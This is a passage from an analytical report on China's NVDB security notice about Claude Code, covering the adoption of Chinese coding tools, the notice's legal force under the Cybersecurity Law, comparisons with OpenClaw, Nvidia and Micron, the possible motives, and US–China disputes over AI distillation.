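Commentators expected Chinese coding tools to benefit. In *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026), Cai Peng, a cybersecurity lawyer at the Beijing firm Zhong Lun, said more Chinese companies would probably abandon foreign AI tools because of security worries and the country's drive for technological self-reliance. Guo made a similar prediction after Alibaba's ban, before the NVDB issued its notice. In *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, Stan (2026) writes that the move to domestic tools is already under way, but bases this on the analysts in Chang's article.

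Investors seem to have expected Chinese AI companies to benefit from the warning. 虎嗅网 reports that on 8 July the Hong Kong shares of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company with a coding tool called ZCode, closed up 13%, and Alibaba's closed up 12%. Other news may have contributed to the rise.

Figures for actual use are scarce. Only Qoder has published totals from both before and after the notice.

| Tool | Company | Before the notice | After the notice |
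|---|---|---|---|
| Qoder | Alibaba | Over 5 million users in May 2026 | Over 8 million users of all Qoder products in September 2026 |
| Trae | ByteDance | User figures from the end of 2025 | No comparable figure |
| CodeBuddy | Tencent | Used by 90% of Tencent's engineers, according to a 2025 company report | No comparable figure |
| ZCode | Zhipu | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |

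Chen reports the May total for Qoder from Alibaba, and 钛媒体's *一间项目室里长出的Qoder* (2026) reports the September total from the Qoder team. The increase of 3 million users in about four months is a modest acceleration at most. Qoder gained about 550,000 users a month between its launch in August 2025 and May, then between 600,000 and 750,000 a month, depending on when in May Alibaba did its count. Part of the later period also came before the notice.

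The two totals may not cover the same products either. The September figure is worldwide and covers the whole Qoder family, which had grown to include cloud agents and "digital employees" for businesses. 钛媒体 does not say whether it counts active users or everyone who ever signed up. Alibaba's own programmers can account for little of the growth, because even if 90,000 of them switched, they would be only 3% of the 3 million.

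Many of the new users may never have considered Claude Code. In September, a Qoder executive said that over 30% of users were not professional developers and that more than half of the tasks were not directly related to writing code (象先志, 2026, *Qoder背后，阿里云的应用难题*). The same article reports that Qoder's annual recurring revenue, its current subscription income projected over a year, had reached $100 million, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

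虎嗅网 notes that Qoder lets developers enter their own keys for outside models, including Claude. A programmer could therefore uninstall Claude Code, switch to Qoder and still send work to Anthropic's models.

Chinese companies had other reasons to switch that summer. Besides the account closures, the American restrictions in June had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. On 2 July, six days before the notice, the research firm Gartner published *第一时间解读:Anthropic Claude Fable 5与Mythos 5模型暂停服务* (Zhao, Chen and Yu, 2026), which urged heads of IT in China to design systems that did not depend on a single model. So even a clear rise in the use of Chinese tools would not show how much the NVDB had contributed.

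虎嗅网 said Chinese tools would be better judged by how many programmers keep using them after switching, how much of the tools' code they accept, and whether outside companies sign contracts. It warned that companies might replace Claude Code to satisfy compliance rules and then find that their programmers hardly used the substitute. One reason could be that the substitute performs worse. In April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while Tencent's Hy3, a model available in CodeBuddy, scored 74.4%.

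By early December, none of the four companies appeared to have published figures on how many former Claude Code users had stayed with its tool. Alibaba was still expanding Qoder. EconoTimes' *Alibaba’s Qoder Launches QBot for 24/7 Cloud Task Execution* (2026) reported that Qoder had added a cloud service for continuous work. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in the September quarter, but that figure covers much more than coding tools.

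## The warning's legal force and purpose

The NVDB's notice was advice, and no article of China's Cybersecurity Law makes it an offence to ignore such a notice. But the law separately requires companies to deal with security risks promptly, so a company that left an affected version of Claude Code on its machines could still be violating the law. No official appears to have explained why the NVDB issued the notice.

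### What the law required of companies

Reuters reported that the NVDB "advised" users to remove or upgrade the affected versions. Chow translates the same passage as saying developers "should immediately uninstall or upgrade", which sounds more like an order. But the NVDB threatened no penalty for users who did nothing.

The current version of China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Under Article 56, when the risk of a cybersecurity incident rises, government departments at provincial level or above must warn the public and announce ways to avoid or reduce the harm. The notice fits that description, although the NVDB did not cite the article. Article 56 places duties only on the departments and does not require anyone to follow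 their advice.

Article 27 requires "network operators" to promptly address security risks such as system vulnerabilities, viruses, attacks and intrusions. The law defines network operators as the owners and managers of networks and the providers of network services, so almost any company with an office network is one. Article 61 sets the fines for neglecting this duty.

| Situation | Fine for the company (yuan) | Fine for the people responsible (yuan) |
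|---|---|---|
| The company neglects its duty | Optional, 10,000 to 50,000 | None |
| It refuses to correct the problem, or the neglect causes harm | 50,000 to 500,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large data leak | 500,000 to 2 million | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million to 10 million | 200,000 to 1 million |

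At the exchange rate CSET gives, the smallest fine for a company is about $1,500 and the largest about $1.5 million.

The 2026 amendments made the smaller fines easier to impose. Regulators previously had to order a correction first, and could fine a company only if it refused or if harm resulted, according to Mondaq's *China's Revised Cybersecurity Law*. They can now fine it immediately. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* points out that the amendments did not change network operators' duties. They therefore did not make risk notices binding.

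A company that reads the notice and keeps version 2.1.150 of Claude Code installed does not break the law merely by disregarding the NVDB. But an inspector could argue that the company failed to address a known risk, and cite the notice as proof that it should have known. The company might reply that the marker was not a vulnerability, virus, attack or intrusion. No court or regulator is known to have settled that question or fined anyone over the notice.

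A regulator could also make the advice compulsory for a particular company. Under Article 58, a department that finds a relatively significant security risk in a network may call in the head of the company that runs it, and the company must then make the changes the department requires.

The NVDB's complaint about consent fits a different part of the law. Article 24 forbids providers of network products to install malicious programs, and requires them to tell users and get their consent if a product collects user information. Anthropic, not its users, would be responsible for any breach. The NVDB did not accuse Anthropic of breaking this rule, which would be awkward to enforce against a company that refuses to serve China. Article 77 lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity, and freeze their assets in severe cases, but they are not known to have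 used it against Anthropic.

### The OpenClaw warnings

A few months earlier, the MIIT had warned about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent created by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. Chinese users nicknamed it "Lobster". Like Claude Code, OpenClaw can carry out tasks on the user's computer.

The ministry issued its first warning on 5 February 2026, after finding that some people were running OpenClaw with weak security settings. It told organisations to check whether their copies were exposed to the public internet and to strengthen identity checks and access controls, but it did not ban the program, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which cites Reuters. CNCERT, the emergency response centre, issued its own alert on 10 March. It warned that OpenClaw's weak default settings made it easy for an attacker who got in to take full control of the system (Liao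 and Chen, 2026, *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*).

The next day the NVDB published guidelines of "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarises. The NVDB drew them up with agent providers, security companies and the operators of platforms that collect vulnerability reports. In the Chinese text carried by Huanqiu, the advice depends on how people use the program. Programmers should preferably run it in a virtual machine or sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. They should also deny it administrator rights, block dangerous commands and have a person approve important operations. The same advice would have been good for Claude Code users and would have protected them from much more than the marker.

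Another notice, for industrial companies, mentioned more than 80 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw and malicious plug-ins that could steal technical drawings and access keys, according to the text on Huanqiu. The Claude Code notice includes no comparable details.

State bodies received stricter instructions. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) cites unnamed people who said that government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, were warned not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing copies to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* calls this a ban, but the article describes a warning.

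The public guidelines on OpenClaw were therefore advice, and any binding requirements came from separate instructions, which unnamed sources disclosed. Chinese agencies may have received similar instructions about Claude Code, but nobody has reported any.

### Nvidia and Micron

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took tougher action in two earlier cases involving American hardware.

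On 31 July 2025 the regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. It cited three laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. It published no test of the chip. Its announcement relied on American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and on unnamed American experts who had reportedly described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work.

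The allegation against Nvidia was more serious than the one against Anthropic, because a remote shutdown would give an outsider control over a customer's equipment. But there was much less public evidence for it. Developers had found the marker in copies of Claude Code that anyone could examine, while nobody had publicly demonstrated a tracking or shutdown function in an H20.

China formally barred some customers from buying the products of only one of these companies, the American memory-chip maker Micron. The Cyberspace Administration opened a security review of Micron's products on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that they had failed because of "relatively serious" security problems. Operators of critical information infrastructure had to stop buying them. Such infrastructure consists of networks, in fields such as energy, finance and transport, whose failure could severely endanger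 national security or the public. The regulator published no technical findings. In June, Micron estimated that about half of its revenue from customers headquartered in China was at risk.

According to CSET's translation, the current law still requires infrastructure operators to obtain such a review before buying products that may affect national security. An operator that uses a product without the required review, or after the product has failed it, must stop and pay a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. The Cyberspace Administration does not appear to have announced a review of Claude Code.

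| Product | Who acted | Stated grounds | Evidence the authorities published | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, July 2026 | NVDB | A mechanism that could send users' data without consent | A range of version numbers | Advice to uninstall or upgrade |
| OpenClaw, February and March 2026 | MIIT, including the NVDB | Weak settings and excessive permissions | Specific risks for each type of use | Public advice, with separate warnings to state bodies |
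| Nvidia H20, July 2025 | Cyberspace Administration | Alleged backdoor risks | Remarks by American lawmakers and experts | Nvidia had to explain itself, and officials reportedly discouraged purchases |
| Micron, March to May 2023 | Cyberspace Administration | Serious security problems | None | A binding ban on purchases by infrastructure operators |

The authorities published the least evidence for the action with the greatest legal force, so the mildness of the Claude Code notice does not show that officials doubted their case. The notice may be mild because the NVDB is a platform for sharing information about vulnerabilities and does not conduct national security reviews.

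### Ordinary security work

The NVDB presented the notice as ordinary security work, and some outsiders agreed that the risk was real. All About Industries quoted Cai Peng, the Beijing lawyer, calling the mechanism a "direct and unacceptable security risk" for any Chinese company. But Cai did not treat the matter as purely technical. He also described Anthropic's stance towards China as "hostile" and was not surprised by the reaction.

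The NVDB allowed users to upgrade to a newer version of the same American program, which supports this reading. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* called this "curious", because Anthropic's models have not gone through the review that China requires. The advice makes more sense if the NVDB's staff were considering which versions contained the code, not whether anyone should use the product.

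The OpenClaw warnings also show that the NVDB was already paying attention to AI agents, including one not made by an American company. In both cases it told users to install official updates and limit the program's connections.

The NVDB called the harm serious without saying why, although it had explained the dangers of OpenClaw at length. It also did not mention transfer stations, which could read all the code their customers sent. One might expect a security office concerned only with protecting Chinese companies' data to mention them.

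### Support for Chinese coding tools

Some commentators, including Cai, expected the notice to push companies towards Chinese products, but predicting that effect is different from saying that the NVDB intended it. The Global Times editorial comes closer to describing an official goal, but the newspaper's argument for self-reliance does not show that the NVDB published the notice to promote it.

Chinese officials had grounds for wanting domestic alternatives. American restrictions had led Anthropic to take its newest models offline in June, which showed that a political decision in Washington could interrupt a tool Chinese programmers relied on. All About Industries reports that Ben Hu, of the Hong Kong China Network Security Association, told companies to treat AI providers as "strategic suppliers" because geopolitics and national security can affect their reliability. This argument for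 avoiding dependence on Claude Code applies whether or not it contains a marker.

The notice was poorly suited to creating customers for Chinese coding tools. The NVDB did not recommend any Chinese product, and its advice about controlling connections applies to Chinese tools as well. It also let users upgrade, which gave them an easy way to stay with Anthropic. The government could have told state-owned companies to switch to domestic tools, but there are no reports that it did.

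Alibaba's ban helped its own tool, Qoder, much more directly. The NVDB published its notice six days after Alibaba's memo, and both referred to a backdoor. Alibaba may have alerted the ministry, since regulators had punished its cloud business in 2021 for failing to report a flaw in other people's software. The NVDB could equally have learned about the marker from the news, as Alibaba may have done. eWeek points out that Alibaba's decision did not independently confirm the NVDB's technical claims. The notice does not confirm Alibaba's claims either, because both may have relied on the same developers' posts.

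### Retaliation in the dispute with the United States

Several news outlets presented the notice as a move in a larger conflict. Chow called it the latest escalation in the AI race between the two countries, and eWeek called it a flashpoint in their technology rivalry. All About Industries described an increasingly tense exchange between Anthropic, Chinese technology companies and Beijing. None of them reported that an official had ordered the notice as a punishment.

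China had grievances that could have motivated retaliation. Anthropic's accusation that operators linked to Alibaba had copied Claude had become public two weeks earlier, and Anthropic had long urged Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. The NVDB also left out facts favourable to Anthropic, such as its public promise to remove the code.

But the developers' discovery on 30 June gave the NVDB a reason to act in early July even without any dispute, so the order of events cannot show that the accusation against Alibaba caused the notice. The NVDB also did not mention distillation, export controls or the American government.

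The notice would also have been weak retaliation. Anthropic had no authorised customers in mainland China to lose, and Chinese programmers had to remove or update the program. The warning could do more harm to the company's reputation elsewhere by worrying foreign customers and investors, and Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June. But if officials had wanted to damage that reputation, they could have published a detailed case or opened a formal investigation. Instead, they told users that an updated version was safe from the alleged backdoor.

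The NVDB may have had more than one of these motives. Its staff might have begun with a routine check and chosen harsher words because the company was Anthropic. The advice is easier to explain as routine security work than as industrial policy or retaliation, but the severe language could also reflect politics. If a Chinese coding tool turns out to hide a similar signal, the NVDB's response would help show whether politics played a part.

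### American measures in July 2026

American politicians had the reverse concern, that American companies were using Chinese AI. On 29 April, more than two months before the NVDB's notice, two committees of the House of Representatives began an inquiry, starting with Airbnb and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) argues that the two companies' use of Chinese models threatens "critical infrastructure Americans use every day".

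The inquiry covers both models that companies use through an online service and open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own servers. The online services raise the same question as Claude Code about what a foreign company learns from the requests it receives. A downloaded model does not have to send anything back to its developer, but the committees are also concerned about how developers trained it. A State Department spokesperson also objected that Chinese models censor dissent and promote Beijing's views, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

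In late July the chairmen sent a similar request for information to the delivery company DoorDash. In the letter, quoted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accept that companies may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customise. They call for safeguards in sensitive uses and for stronger American open-weight models. The inquiry did not prohibit American companies from using Chinese models.

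The White House made a more direct accusation on 22 July, when its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had secretly distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Moonshot had released its Kimi K3 model the week before. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to develop K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

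Some AI researchers called the accusation "political" and "reckless", and argued that copyright does not protect a model's outputs. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, mocked the idea that the company could have trained K3 in the 15 days between Fable 5's public release on 1 July and K3's launch. However, All About Industries explains that Fable 5 returned on 1 July after American restrictions had taken it offline in June. Moonshot could therefore have collected outputs before the suspension, although this does not show that it did.

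On 23 July, the Chinese foreign ministry answered a reporter's question about the accusation that Moonshot had copied Fable 5, according to National Business Daily's *白宫高官指责月之暗面复制美国大模型* (2026). The ministry's spokesman, Lin Jian, credited China's progress in AI to technological self-reliance and international cooperation. He said China had always opposed turning technology and trade into political tools, which would disrupt the development of AI and serve nobody's interests, according to Phoenix Television's *美方指控中国人工智能企业抄袭，外交部回应* (2026). In the published answer, Lin did not address whether Moonshot had copied Fable 5 or mention the warning about Claude Code.

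Senior American officials then announced investigations, financial sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese AI companies accused of unauthorised distillation. All About Industries reports that on 27 July China called this "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.
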